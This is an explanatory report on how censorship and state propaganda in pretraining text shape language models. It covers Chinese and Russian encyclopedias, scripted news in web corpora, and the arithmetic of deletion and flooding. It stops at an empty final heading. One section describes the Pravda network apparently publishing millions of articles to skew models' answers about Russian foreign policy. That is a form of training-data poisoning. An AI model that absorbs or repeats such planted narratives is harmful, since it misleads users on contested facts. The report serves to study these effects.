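# How censored pretraining text shapes what language models believe

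## What a model learns from text, and where censorship can enter

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on such models. A model picks up facts and opinions from text, much of it from the public internet, and governments have been changing that text for decades. They delete posts, block websites, give newspapers articles to print, and frighten writers into leaving things out. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses the term "censorship bias" for the slant a model's output acquires from sanitized text, meaning the text that remains after deletion, alteration and self-censorship.

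Most of the evidence concerns China, which censors on a large scale and whose methods researchers have documented closely. The same mechanism can operate wherever a state controls a good share of what people write in a language and a developer trains a model on that writing.

### The stages of training

Developers first collect a corpus, the body of text on which they will train the model. They usually start with Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of billions of web pages. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, reports that Common Crawl supplies 85.3 percent of the three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Dolma, a public corpus. Developers then remove duplicates, pornography and boilerplate, and often keep only pages that an automatic classifier rates as well written. If a censor removed a page before Common Crawl's software reached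 it, the corpus will not contain the page or any sign that it is missing.

Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, comes next. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. It repeats this across the whole corpus. Nothing in this process rewards truth, because the model is trained to predict sentences from a government script in the same way as sentences from a court record.

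The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained the largest model in its *K2-Horizon* report (2026) on 15.1 trillion tokens. The team then trained it on about 1.9 trillion more in "mid-training", which uses the same method on more carefully chosen documents. The team credits pretraining with most of what the model knows.

A model at this point is called a base model. It can continue any text but has not been trained as an assistant. Anyone who has its weights can continue training it to predict the next word in more documents. This is called continued pretraining, and researchers use it to find out how a particular kind of text affects a model.

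Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on sample requests paired with good replies. Then people or other AI systems compare several replies to the same request, and further training makes the preferred kind of reply more probable. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to refuse some requests. The method for teaching a model to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions works just as well on a question about a banned political party. This is Ball and Hackemann's central worry in *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments and companies could use safety techniques for censorship.

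Finally, the company builds the model into a product. It adds hidden instructions about how to behave, and often separate filtering programs that don't change the weights. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes filters in Chinese chatbots on the user's question, on the web search that the chatbot runs, and on the reply as the model generates it. A filter on the reply can act so late that the user sees the text first. When AIthropology Lab asked nine models about feminism in China for *The answers that disappear* (2026), text twice appeared on the screen and then vanished, probably because of a late filter like this.

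In practice these stages overlap, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that developers have no standard definition of the middle one. The K2 Team's pretraining data include text in the form of instructions and replies, and about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which software generated. So a recent base model may have learned from a good deal of assistant-style writing, possibly picking up the habits of the older models that produced it. It may therefore not be a clean record of what the web contained.

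### What "belief" means

It is convenient to say that a model believes something. The word is shorthand for three things that researchers can measure.

A model learns associations, facts and stances from text. Associations are the links it makes between words, for instance whether it places "protest" closer to "courage" or to "disorder". Facts are details it can recall, such as the date of an election or the name of a prisoner. A stance is the side an answer takes when it describes a leader or a policy. These can vary independently. For example, a model may give the correct date and place of a massacre and in the same sentence describe it as the restoration of order.

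None of this implies that a model has a mind. An encyclopedia carries the information that Paris is the capital of France without believing it, and *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a language model can also carry information without believing it. Philosophers still disagree about whether models have anything more that should count as belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, take a practical approach and ask whether attributing a degree of belief to a model helps an observer predict its other answers.

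*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses stricter tests to measure how deeply a model believes a claim. It checks whether the model uses the claim in tasks only loosely related to it, whether the model still holds the claim after being argued with, and whether it represents the claim internally the way it represents ordinary facts. Most research on censorship measures something simpler, usually the stance of an answer on a single occasion, which doesn't show how firmly the model holds that stance.

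### One question, three failures

On the night of 3 June 1989, the Chinese army moved into Beijing to clear pro-democracy protesters from Tiananmen Square, and soldiers killed hundreds of civilians, perhaps thousands. The Chinese authorities have suppressed discussion of it ever since. A chatbot asked what happened that night can fail to give an accurate answer for three different reasons.

Suppose censors had deleted every account of the killings from the text that a model's developers collected. The model has no list of known events to check, so it would still predict likely words. It might describe an ordinary summer evening or a student festival, unless post-training had taught it to admit ignorance. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) includes a reply that looks like this kind of error. Asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate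 whom China imprisoned, a Chinese model called him "a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology".

Now suppose that the corpus did cover that night, but only in thousands of copies of the government's version. The model would fluently give the right date and the right square, and say that the authorities put down a counter-revolutionary riot. The reply would not sound evasive, and a reader who did not know the history would have no reason to doubt it. Pan and Xu give a milder example. When they asked a model about internet censorship, it replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and left out the Great Firewall, the national system for blocking foreign sites.

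In the remaining case, the corpus included foreign reporting and survivors' accounts, and the base model could have completed a sentence about the shootings correctly, but post-training taught it to decline. The user gets an apology, perhaps in the words that Pan and Xu quote from the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM: "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information". A filter around the product looks much the same to the user, although the model behind it may have been able to answer fully.

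Different causes can produce the same kind of reply. The false biography of Liu Xiaobo could come from a gap in the corpus, or from post-training that pushed the model away from the true biography and put nothing in its place. A developer can also train a model to recite the official version, and its replies then read just like those of a model pretrained on a one-sided corpus. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) sorts replies into "hard" censorship, meaning refusals, and "soft" censorship, meaning the omission of critical elements. These categories are useful for describing an answer, but they don't identify the stage of training that produced it.

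News coverage routinely conflates the causes. In October 2026, CBS News described Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square" and also reported that it was "programmed for censorship", both in *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. Taken literally, these explanations conflict, because if the model has no trace of the event in its weights, a programmer has nothing to suppress.

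### Why the cause matters

Different people are responsible for each cause. Censors, platform moderators and ordinary people who decided against posting something all create gaps in the corpus. Many of them acted years before anyone trained a chatbot, with human readers in mind. Propaganda departments and the newspapers that print their copy produce one-sided text. Developers train the refusals, although in China they work under rules that dictate much of what a model must refuse and also cover the training data.

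Ordered refusals and censored text also affect different companies. A government can order refusals only from developers it has some power over. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, contrast this direct control with influence through the text itself, which can affect models the state does not regulate. An American company that collects Chinese web pages gets what the censors didn't remove and what the state added. Its chatbot might then repeat Beijing's account to a Chinese speaker in Toronto, even though no one at the company intended it to.

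When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them also gets the effects of its post-training. According to CBS News, users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen more than three billion times, and Airbnb and Uber are among the companies that use it. Censorship that Alibaba trained into the model under Chinese law can therefore appear in a Californian company's product. A filter does not spread this way because it is part of the developer's service and is not included in the weights.

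This distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. A cleverly worded request or a little retraining may bring out facts that a model has learned but won't state. Neither will help if the model never learned them. Ball and Hackemann write that a model cannot generate information that was absent from pretraining unless someone adds it in post-training or supplies it with the question. An engineer who misdiagnoses the problem and removes the refusals from a model that never learned the facts will end up with one that confidently makes up answers, which is arguably worse than refusing.

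One-sided text is hard to correct. The model already has plenty of material on the subject and does not refuse to discuss it, so there is no gap to fill or refusal to remove. Correcting the slant requires enough text from the other side to counter what the model has already learned. Censorship may not account for all of the slant. People write about their own country's institutions differently from outsiders, so a corpus of uncensored Chinese writing might still be more favorable to China than an English one.

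Ball and Hackemann rank the points of control by depth, calling changes to the pretraining data "fundamental", changes in post-training "persistent" and run-time filters "superficial". The ranking is plausible and matches the cost of each, since pretraining again from scratch is far more expensive than editing a filter. But it is a judgment in a position paper, and only experiments can settle whether a slant from the corpus outlasts later training.

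### Why base models are hard to question

Testing a base model, which has not yet been trained to refuse or to be polite, could help separate these causes. But asking it about 3 June 1989 may not produce an answer, because base models continue text. On the web, a question often appears in a list of questions or at the start of a forum thread, so a base model may continue with more questions or a forum argument. Barolo shows a small base model extending an instruction as if it were a passage, while the post-trained version of the same model replies to it.

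To study what a base model believes, a researcher can write the opening of a sentence ("On the night of 3 June 1989, soldiers in Beijing") and see how the model finishes it, or compare the probabilities it gives to two possible endings. The researcher can also put several questions with their answers before the real question, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation. With all these methods, the wording of the prompt affects the result. An opening written like a party newspaper tends to get an ending in the same style, while one that sounds like a human rights report tends to get a different ending. The same base model can produce both, and neither is obviously what it "really" believes. Post-training narrows this range to a single voice, which makes the model far easier to question, but the developer's choices then affect every reply.

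Outsiders often have no access to the base model, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about their training text. Outsiders then have to work from the finished product, whose answers combine the effects of the corpus, post-training and filters. The rest of the subject depends on how much of a censored or slanted answer comes from the corpus and how much from what the developer did afterwards, and on whether later training can remove the effects of the corpus.

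## How censorship gets into training text

Most censorship of training text happens before any developer collects it. China now requires its AI companies to filter the text again before they train on it.

Encyclopedias are the clearest example. Developers like to train models on Wikipedia because it is large, free to copy and covers almost every subject. Chinese has two big online encyclopedias, and the Chinese government blocks one and allows the other to operate under censorship.

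### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Chinese Wikipedia started in 2001, and the Chinese government has blocked it on and off ever since. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) dates the lasting block of the Chinese edition to 19 May 2015. The government later blocked every other language edition. People in mainland China can still reach the site through a virtual private network, which routes their traffic around the block, but few do.

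Blocking a site reduces its readership. In *Censorship's Effect on Incidental Exposure to Information*, Pan and Roberts (2020) built a timeline of views for 372,208 Chinese Wikipedia pages. Yang and Roberts cite the paper's estimate that the 2015 block reduced the site's traffic by about three million page views a day.

The block also reduces contributions to the site, including those from people who can still use it. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, studied an earlier block of Chinese Wikipedia, in 2005, and found that contributions from people who could still use the site fell by 42.8 percent on average. Zhang and Zhu think the reason is social, since people get more out of contributing when more people are around. Chinese Wikipedia was young in 2005, so the effect in 2015 may have been larger or smaller.

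The block on the Chinese-language encyclopedia kept potential contributors in mainland China from writing articles, so censors had nothing of theirs to delete. The remaining contributors were mostly people outside the mainland. The encyclopedia is uncensored, but it isn't a neutral sample of what Chinese speakers think.

Baidu Baike, owned by the search company Baidu, has taken Wikipedia's place in China. Yang and Roberts describe its rules. Reviewers check edits before they appear, and editors must register their real names, whereas Wikipedia publishes edits at once and allows anonymous editors. On sensitive topics, such as national leaders, politics or the military, Baike's editors may cite only government media like the news agency Xinhua and the *People's Daily*.

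Review before publication blocks unwanted edits. The real-name rule probably works earlier, because someone the police can identify may decide not to write the edit. The rule on sources affects the text that does appear. An editor describing a national leader can use only what state media have printed about him, so even a careful and honest entry will be a summary of state news.

Yang and Roberts name several subjects that Chinese Wikipedia covers and Baidu Baike does not, including the killings of June 1989, the Democracy Wall protests of the late 1970s, and the activists Chen Guangcheng and Wu'erkaixi. They point out that nobody can tell how many gaps are due to censorship without seeing an internal list, since some entries may be missing because nobody has written them. But when they tried to create entries titled "June Fourth Movement" and "Wu'erkaixi", the site automatically returned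 an error, which shows that those two were censored. Self-censorship is harder to study because people leave no record of what they decided not to write.

In 2019 Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, though entry counts don't measure the amount of text. Yang and Roberts suggest that this difference may be why researchers building Chinese language software increasingly used Baike. A developer who chooses Baike for its size also gets censored text. The choice affects even simple software. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, differ on political subjects depending on which encyclopedia they are built from.

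### A rewritten Russian Wikipedia

Ruwiki is a censored version of Russian Wikipedia. Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of the organization that supports Wikipedia in Russia, launched it in June 2023 as a "fork", a full copy that then develops separately. Its editors alter the copied articles to comply with Russian law.

Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, compared about 1.9 million articles in Russian Wikipedia and its fork, Ruwiki. They searched Wikipedia's editing history for the latest Ruwiki version of each article and counted the article as an untouched copy if they found a match. Otherwise, they went back to the last version the two sites shared and extracted everything Ruwiki's editors had changed since.

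Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 articles, or 1.75 percent. Another 0.92 percent were unavailable. In nearly half of the changed articles, the editors had altered only details such as categories, references and formatting. But the changed articles drew 14.2 percent of Russian Wikipedia's page views. They were also more contentious than the rest, and Wikipedia editors undid each other's changes to them almost twice as often. Ruwiki's editors had changed 77.5 percent of the articles linked to both Ukraine and Russia.

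Trokhymovych and colleagues then used a small OpenAI model to summarize the edits and sort them into groups. About 44 percent of the changes concerned the Russian invasion of Ukraine:

- 24 percent moved occupied places from Ukraine to Russia, for instance by replacing "Donetsk Oblast", the Ukrainian province, with "Donetsk People's Republic".
- 11 percent changed the vocabulary of the war, removing words such as "invasion" and "war".
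- 8 percent changed or removed information about sanctions.

Editors also added references to Russian government websites and removed references to Ukrainian ones. Many of the other changes were routine, such as updated templates and age labels on pages about adult films. The percentages are approximate because a language model classified the changes and also evaluated its own classifications.

The timing of Ruwiki's edits suggests that some of its editors may be paid. About 53 percent of them fell within one nine-hour stretch of the working day, Monday to Friday, compared with 40 percent of edits on Russian Wikipedia. Trokhymovych and colleagues also offer a more innocent explanation, that Wikipedia's editors live in more time zones.

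Medeyko has announced plans to train language models on Ruwiki. A developer could easily miss the changes, because a random check of 40 articles would have about an even chance of including no changed ones, and most changed articles would look normal without the original beside them. The comparison covers only May to September 2023, when the site was new, and leaves out articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch, so it probably understates how far the two encyclopedias have since diverged.

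### Scripted news on the Chinese web

News is a more direct route. The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party writes articles and orders newspapers to print them, and other websites copy the text. To measure how much of this text ends up in training data, Waight and colleagues gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both kinds "state-coordinated media". They looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public corpus built from Common Crawl, which includes about 189 million documents in Chinese.

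Their method counts runs of five consecutive words. Software splits each document into words, since written Chinese has no spaces between them, and lists every five-word run. A 404-word article has 400 runs. The software then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the formula is:

similarity = shared runs ÷ √(runs in document A × runs in document B)

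The result is 0 if the documents share no runs and 1 if they have exactly the same ones. Waight and colleagues counted a pair as a match at 0.2 or above. Two documents of equal length reach that score when they share a fifth of their runs. Web pages often include menus and advertisements as well as the article, so a page might have 1,000 runs when the government script has only 400. To match, the two would need to share 127 runs, or nearly a third of the script.

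Few unrelated documents would reach this score by chance. Changing one word in the middle of a passage breaks five runs, so the method finds copying but misses thorough paraphrases. People who read matched pairs generally suspected copying too. The score doesn't show which document is the source, and both may contain text copied from a third.

Waight and colleagues found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX, share substantial wording with state-coordinated media. The rate was about the same for pages that mentioned soccer or the weather. It was higher for pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28 to 23.98 percent. The highest rate was for pages that mentioned plenums, the full meetings of the Party's Central Committee, according to the project's website (*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training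 data?*).

Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from known government or news domains. A developer who excluded all those domains would still keep most of the matched text, because other sites have copied or quoted it. Some foreign news outlets also quote scripted articles.

When Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX in the same way for wording from state-coordinated media and from Chinese Wikipedia, they found 12 times as many matches for state-coordinated media. This is a fairer comparison than the one on the website, where the 1.64 percent is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's domain. The website's comparison includes copies of state media anywhere on the web but counts Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia.

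Baidu Baike has about 16 times as many entries as Chinese Wikipedia, but all of Baidu's sites together, including Baike, supply only about two and a half times as many CulturaX documents. How much Baike influences a model therefore depends on whether the developer collects it separately or relies on a general web crawl.

To check the result, the team repeated the search with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and about 90,000 transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news. Political pages again matched more often than others. Pages about soccer and the weather matched more often than in the first search, as expected, since Xinhua covers those topics too.

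Waight and colleagues think their figures are too low, because their two collections contain only part of what the state coordinates. The figures also don't measure how much text censors have deleted. Suppose a hundred pages discuss a leader, and twelve of them copy a government script. If censors delete fifty of the other pages, the scripted share doubles from 12 to 24 percent, although the state has published nothing new. A high match rate may therefore come from added text, deleted text or both.

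Money also affects what the crawler finds. State outlets often make their articles free, while many independent newspapers charge readers, and some, including the *New York Times*, have sued AI companies for using their work. Waight and colleagues argue that this makes state media more likely to end up in training text. These differences would have that effect even if the government censored nothing.

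Ahmed and colleagues ran a broader search for Chinese government and state media websites in Common Crawl itself and found content from 325 of the 326 domains on their list. This shows that Common Crawl has not systematically left such sites out, but it is little guide to how much of their content the archive holds, since a domain with one archived page counts the same as a domain with a million.

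### Traces in commercial models

Since outsiders can't search OpenAI's or Anthropic's training text, Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorized state-coordinated media. A model memorizes only a small part of its training text, mostly passages that recur often. If it can complete a long, distinctive phrase word for word, that phrase was probably in its training text.

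The team used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorized if the two endings differed by only a few small changes, such as punctuation. They left out phrases that a model refused to complete.

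The models had memorized between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, rates at least as high as those for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. It is unlikely that the models simply predicted the endings because official language is formulaic, since the team estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones.

The team chose phrases that a model would be likely to have memorized if it had seen them, so the percentages don't measure how much state media the models were trained on or how much of it they remember. The result is good evidence that this material was in the training text, but it doesn't show where the companies got it. The main test, in January 2025, covered models such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which their developers have since replaced. Waight and colleagues report that the result held for the newest models available when they published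 in 2026.

### Propaganda that crawlers can read

China's scripted news was written for people, and its effect on models seems to have been accidental. The Pravda network may be different. It is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of articles. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab judges in *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) that the network is almost certainly meant to influence language models.

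The researchers found 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. They attribute the growth partly to the site's sitemap, a file that lists its pages and makes them easy for crawlers to collect.

The increase is steep, but a single monthly crawl contains roughly two billion items, so 40,000 articles are a tiny share. They could matter more on a narrow subject that few others write about. DFRLab's researchers predict that the articles will almost certainly skew models' answers about Russian foreign policy. Their audit doesn't test this prediction, because the model they examined, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text up to December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles.

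The researchers could test older propaganda by giving the base model the opening of an article and seeing whether it produced the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article in which the Russian state outlet RT made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from "Reliable Russian News", part of the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held almost 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out of the training data, or the model may have learned from them without memorizing them. Either way, the number of pages in Common Crawl doesn't reliably show what a model has memorized.

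Web design sometimes determines whether state media gets into training text. Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names. Many of its sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in a reader's browser. Common Crawl's software doesn't run JavaScript, so it had saved the pages that the researchers checked without their articles. It did save the network's press releases, which don't need JavaScript. Llama could reproduce one about a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War, but may have learned it from PR Newswire, a commercial service that also distributed the release.

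### Chinese rules on training data

Chinese developers have their own legal duties under the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research that isn't offered to that public. Article 7 requires companies to use training data from lawful sources and to improve its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", but it doesn't require them to remove political criticism. Article 4 bans several kinds of content from AI services, including content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image.

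Two national standards, both in force since 1 November 2025, turn these principles into procedures for training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) covers AI services in general. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organizations that drafted it. The same agency's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) covers only training data.

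Both standards aim to keep out "illegal and unhealthy information", which they define with a list of 29 risks. The list includes material that many developers in any country would try to remove, such as pornography and promotion of terrorism, but it also includes subverting state power, undermining national unity and harming the national image. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated a draft of the data standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). In the introduction, CSET explains that "safety" in the standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

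A company that follows the standards works in this order:

1. It checks a random sample from each source, such as a website or a public dataset, before collecting anything. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy, it may not collect from that source.
2. It samples the collected data again and discards any source that exceeds 5 percent.
3. It filters all the remaining data with keywords, automatic classifiers, human checks or other methods. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, and the company should update it every week.
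4. It tests the result. At least 96 percent of 4,000 or more randomly chosen items must pass a human check, and at least 98 percent of a larger sample must pass an automatic one.

The 5 percent limit applies to whole sources, so it can remove much more than the offending pages. If one in ten articles on a Chinese-language news site abroad attacked the Party, the site would exceed the limit, and the corpus would also lose its reporting on sport, science and the weather. Keyword filters can also remove too much. Pages that praise a dissident and pages that denounce him both contain his name, so a crude filter might delete the government's account along with everyone else's.

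Companies that use foreign data must combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data in the same batch of training, though neither standard gives a figure. CSET's translators note that "foreign" means anything from outside the mainland, including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so much of the least censored writing in Chinese counts as foreign.

It is uncertain how strictly companies follow these standards. They are recommendations, not laws, although the general standard is intended to support the official registration of AI services. According to CSET's introduction to the translation, it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. The general standard builds on technical guidance from February 2024, so some companies may have begun filtering this way well before November 2025.

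The companies themselves should know how much they remove. The data standard requires them to record the web address of each online source and document their filtering. Under the Interim Measures, regulators can also make them explain where their training data came from. The standards don't require them to publish any of these records.

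## How missing and repeated text changes what a model predicts

Censoring a corpus changes what a model predicts because pretraining rewards the model for giving each continuation the same probability that it has in the corpus.

### Why a model reproduces its corpus

At each position in the corpus, the training software looks up the probability that the model gave to the actual next token and takes its negative logarithm. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these values over the corpus:

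loss = average of −log p(w | s)

Here s is the text so far, w is the next token, and p(w | s) is the probability the model gives w.

Suppose that only two words ever follow "The protesters were" in a corpus. "Brave" follows in a share q of cases, and "rioters" in the rest. If the model gives "brave" the probability x, its average loss at this point is:

loss = −q log x − (1 − q) log(1 − x)

The slope of this curve is −q/x + (1 − q)/(1 − x), which is zero only when x equals q. If "brave" follows in 9 percent of cases, the loss is therefore lowest, at 0.30, when the model gives "brave" a probability of 9 percent. A model that treated the two words as equally likely would have a loss of 0.69, and training would move its prediction for "brave" toward 9 percent.

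Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) show in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* that, for a vocabulary of any size, the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The constant is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can reduce. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the corpus, and it is zero only when the two match. Training moves real models toward that match, though they never reach it exactly.

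The training loss is averaged only over text that somebody published and a crawler found. Developers usually check a model by measuring its loss on text they held back from training. If that text comes from the same crawl, it has the same gaps, so a model trained on censored text will score well.

A model could still favor the truth if true statements were easier to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50 percent of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave it 59 percent. When all the errors for each type of problem followed a single false rule, models of four sizes gave the correct solution between 43.5 and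 48.8 percent. Krestnikov attributes the results below 50 percent to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

A government script is more like the consistent rule than the random errors, since it gives the same account wherever it appears. The comparison is loose, because the experiment used small models doing mathematics, and the models slightly favored the correct answers over one false rule of a different design. But the experiment gives no reason to expect pretraining to filter out a coordinated falsehood.

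### Deletion and flooding in numbers

Let p be the share of texts on a topic that are critical of the government, and d the fraction of those that censors remove. What remains is p(1 − d) critical texts for every 1 − p favorable ones, so:

surviving critical share = p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose a training set contains 50 critical and 50 favorable texts. Deleting 90 percent of the critical ones leaves 55 texts, of which 5, or about 9 percent, are critical. If the government then adds 100 copies of a favorable script, the critical texts are 5 out of 155, or about 3 percent.

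| What happens to the corpus | Critical texts | Favorable texts | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No censorship | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Deletion only | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Flooding only | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| Deletion and flooding | 5 | 150 | 3% |

Deletion is more efficient in this example. To bring the critical share down to 9 percent by flooding alone, the government would have to add 450 copies, ten times the number of texts that the censors deleted. But the flooded corpus would still contain all 50 critical texts, and a model could learn facts from them.

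These figures weight all texts equally, but the loss is summed over tokens, so a long investigation has more influence than a short script. They also apply only to contexts that could continue either way. After the words "Survivors recall that", most continuations may come from the critical texts, even if those texts are rare overall. The model learns separate probabilities for each context, so a base model's answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

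### Collecting more text

If a developer doubles the crawl, it contains 10 critical texts out of 310, which is still about 3 percent. Collecting more text from the same source reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for what the source leaves out.

Different sources can have the same gaps. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents covered each quiz fact in five mostly English corpora. Ranking the facts by document count gave nearly the same order in all five, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Laws can also make sources agree on censored topics. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, argues that Russian-language web text on legally restricted subjects, such as LGBT rights, tends to carry a single state-endorsed view because Russia suppresses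 the alternatives. The model's developers therefore filter Russian text by topic as well as by website. Filtering removes the slanted text but can't supply the writing that the law prevented.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, counters flooding. If it reduces the 100 copies to one, the critical share returns to 5 out of 56, or 9 percent. Deduplication cannot raise the share further because it does not restore deleted texts.

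Developers have good reasons to deduplicate anyway. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, an English web corpus. Models they trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorized passages a tenth as often. But *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that even heavily deduplicated corpora retain near-copies and paraphrased templates. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a finding that a near-copy adds about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy.

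*FineWeb2* (2025), a web corpus in more than 1,000 languages, uses software that compares documents by their five-word sequences and keeps one from each group of similar documents. At the settings used, the software has a 92 percent chance of detecting a match if two documents share 80 percent of their combined sequences, but only about a 5 percent chance if they share 50 percent. It would therefore usually miss a script that a newspaper surrounds with its own reporting, along with many of the partial copies that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX.

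*FineWeb2* then adds back some repetition, repeating documents up to ten times if their original number of copies tends to go with good quality. In French, documents that occurred only once and those with the most copies fell outside this range. A script that a moderate number of sites had reposted could therefore count ten times, while a witness's account on a single blog would count only once.

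Mixing in uncensored text works better, but it takes a lot of text. Adding 100 texts, half of them critical, to the censored and flooded corpus raises the critical share from 3 to 22 percent, and adding 1,000 raises it to 44 percent. If the developer deduplicates the corpus first, adding 100 texts raises the share to 35 percent.

### What deletion does to recall

Deletion also leaves the model fewer documents to learn a fact from. Kandpal and colleagues counted a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the subject and the answer. For the question of where Dante was born, a relevant document would mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when the corpus had around ten relevant documents, and over 55 percent when it had around 10,000.

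Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so the team ran a deletion experiment. They removed every document relevant to a sample of questions, which amounted to about 30 percent of C4, and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. This is good evidence that the documents themselves matter, although the method of finding them was rough. In a manual check, only about 60 percent of the documents it found contained information relevant to the question.

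Newer models show the same dependence. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. They fitted this formula to 16 of the models:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S + constant)

P is the number of weights in the model, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Model size and topic together explained 60 percent of the variation in quality.

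In this formula, removing 90 percent of the works on a topic lowers the sum by 0.46, which would reduce a score of 0.50 to 0.39. Halving the model's size has almost the same effect. A large model might therefore still score well on a famous event after most documents about it are removed, as long as thousands remain. The calculation is only illustrative, since Smith and colleagues could not inspect the training text and did not vary it themselves. Larger size also doesn't fully make up for scarce text. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model they tested, scored 0.90 on climate change, which had about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which had 32.

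When models can't recall an answer, they often assemble one from common material. One small Llama model gave nine political science references, and eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years. A Qwen model used the surname Smith in its references on all 24 topics.

The proof by Saunshi and colleagues covers only contexts that occur in the corpus, which helps explain such inventions. If censors have removed a subject completely, the loss does not determine what should follow its name, so the model extends patterns from similar contexts. It could, for example, describe the night of 3 June 1989 as an ordinary summer evening.

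A wrong answer still doesn't prove that the fact is missing. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the key name or date and asked it to supply the rest. They then asked about the same fact in other ways. The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not reliably answer questions about 25 to 33 percent of them without first reasoning in writing.

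This problem was worst for rare facts. The strongest models had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones, but their recall of the rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. If censors delete only some of the documents about an event, a model may therefore store information about the event but mention it only when the prompt closely resembles one of the surviving documents. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the models had stored but could not directly recall. It would help much less with a fact that censors had removed from every document.

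### What flooding does to answers

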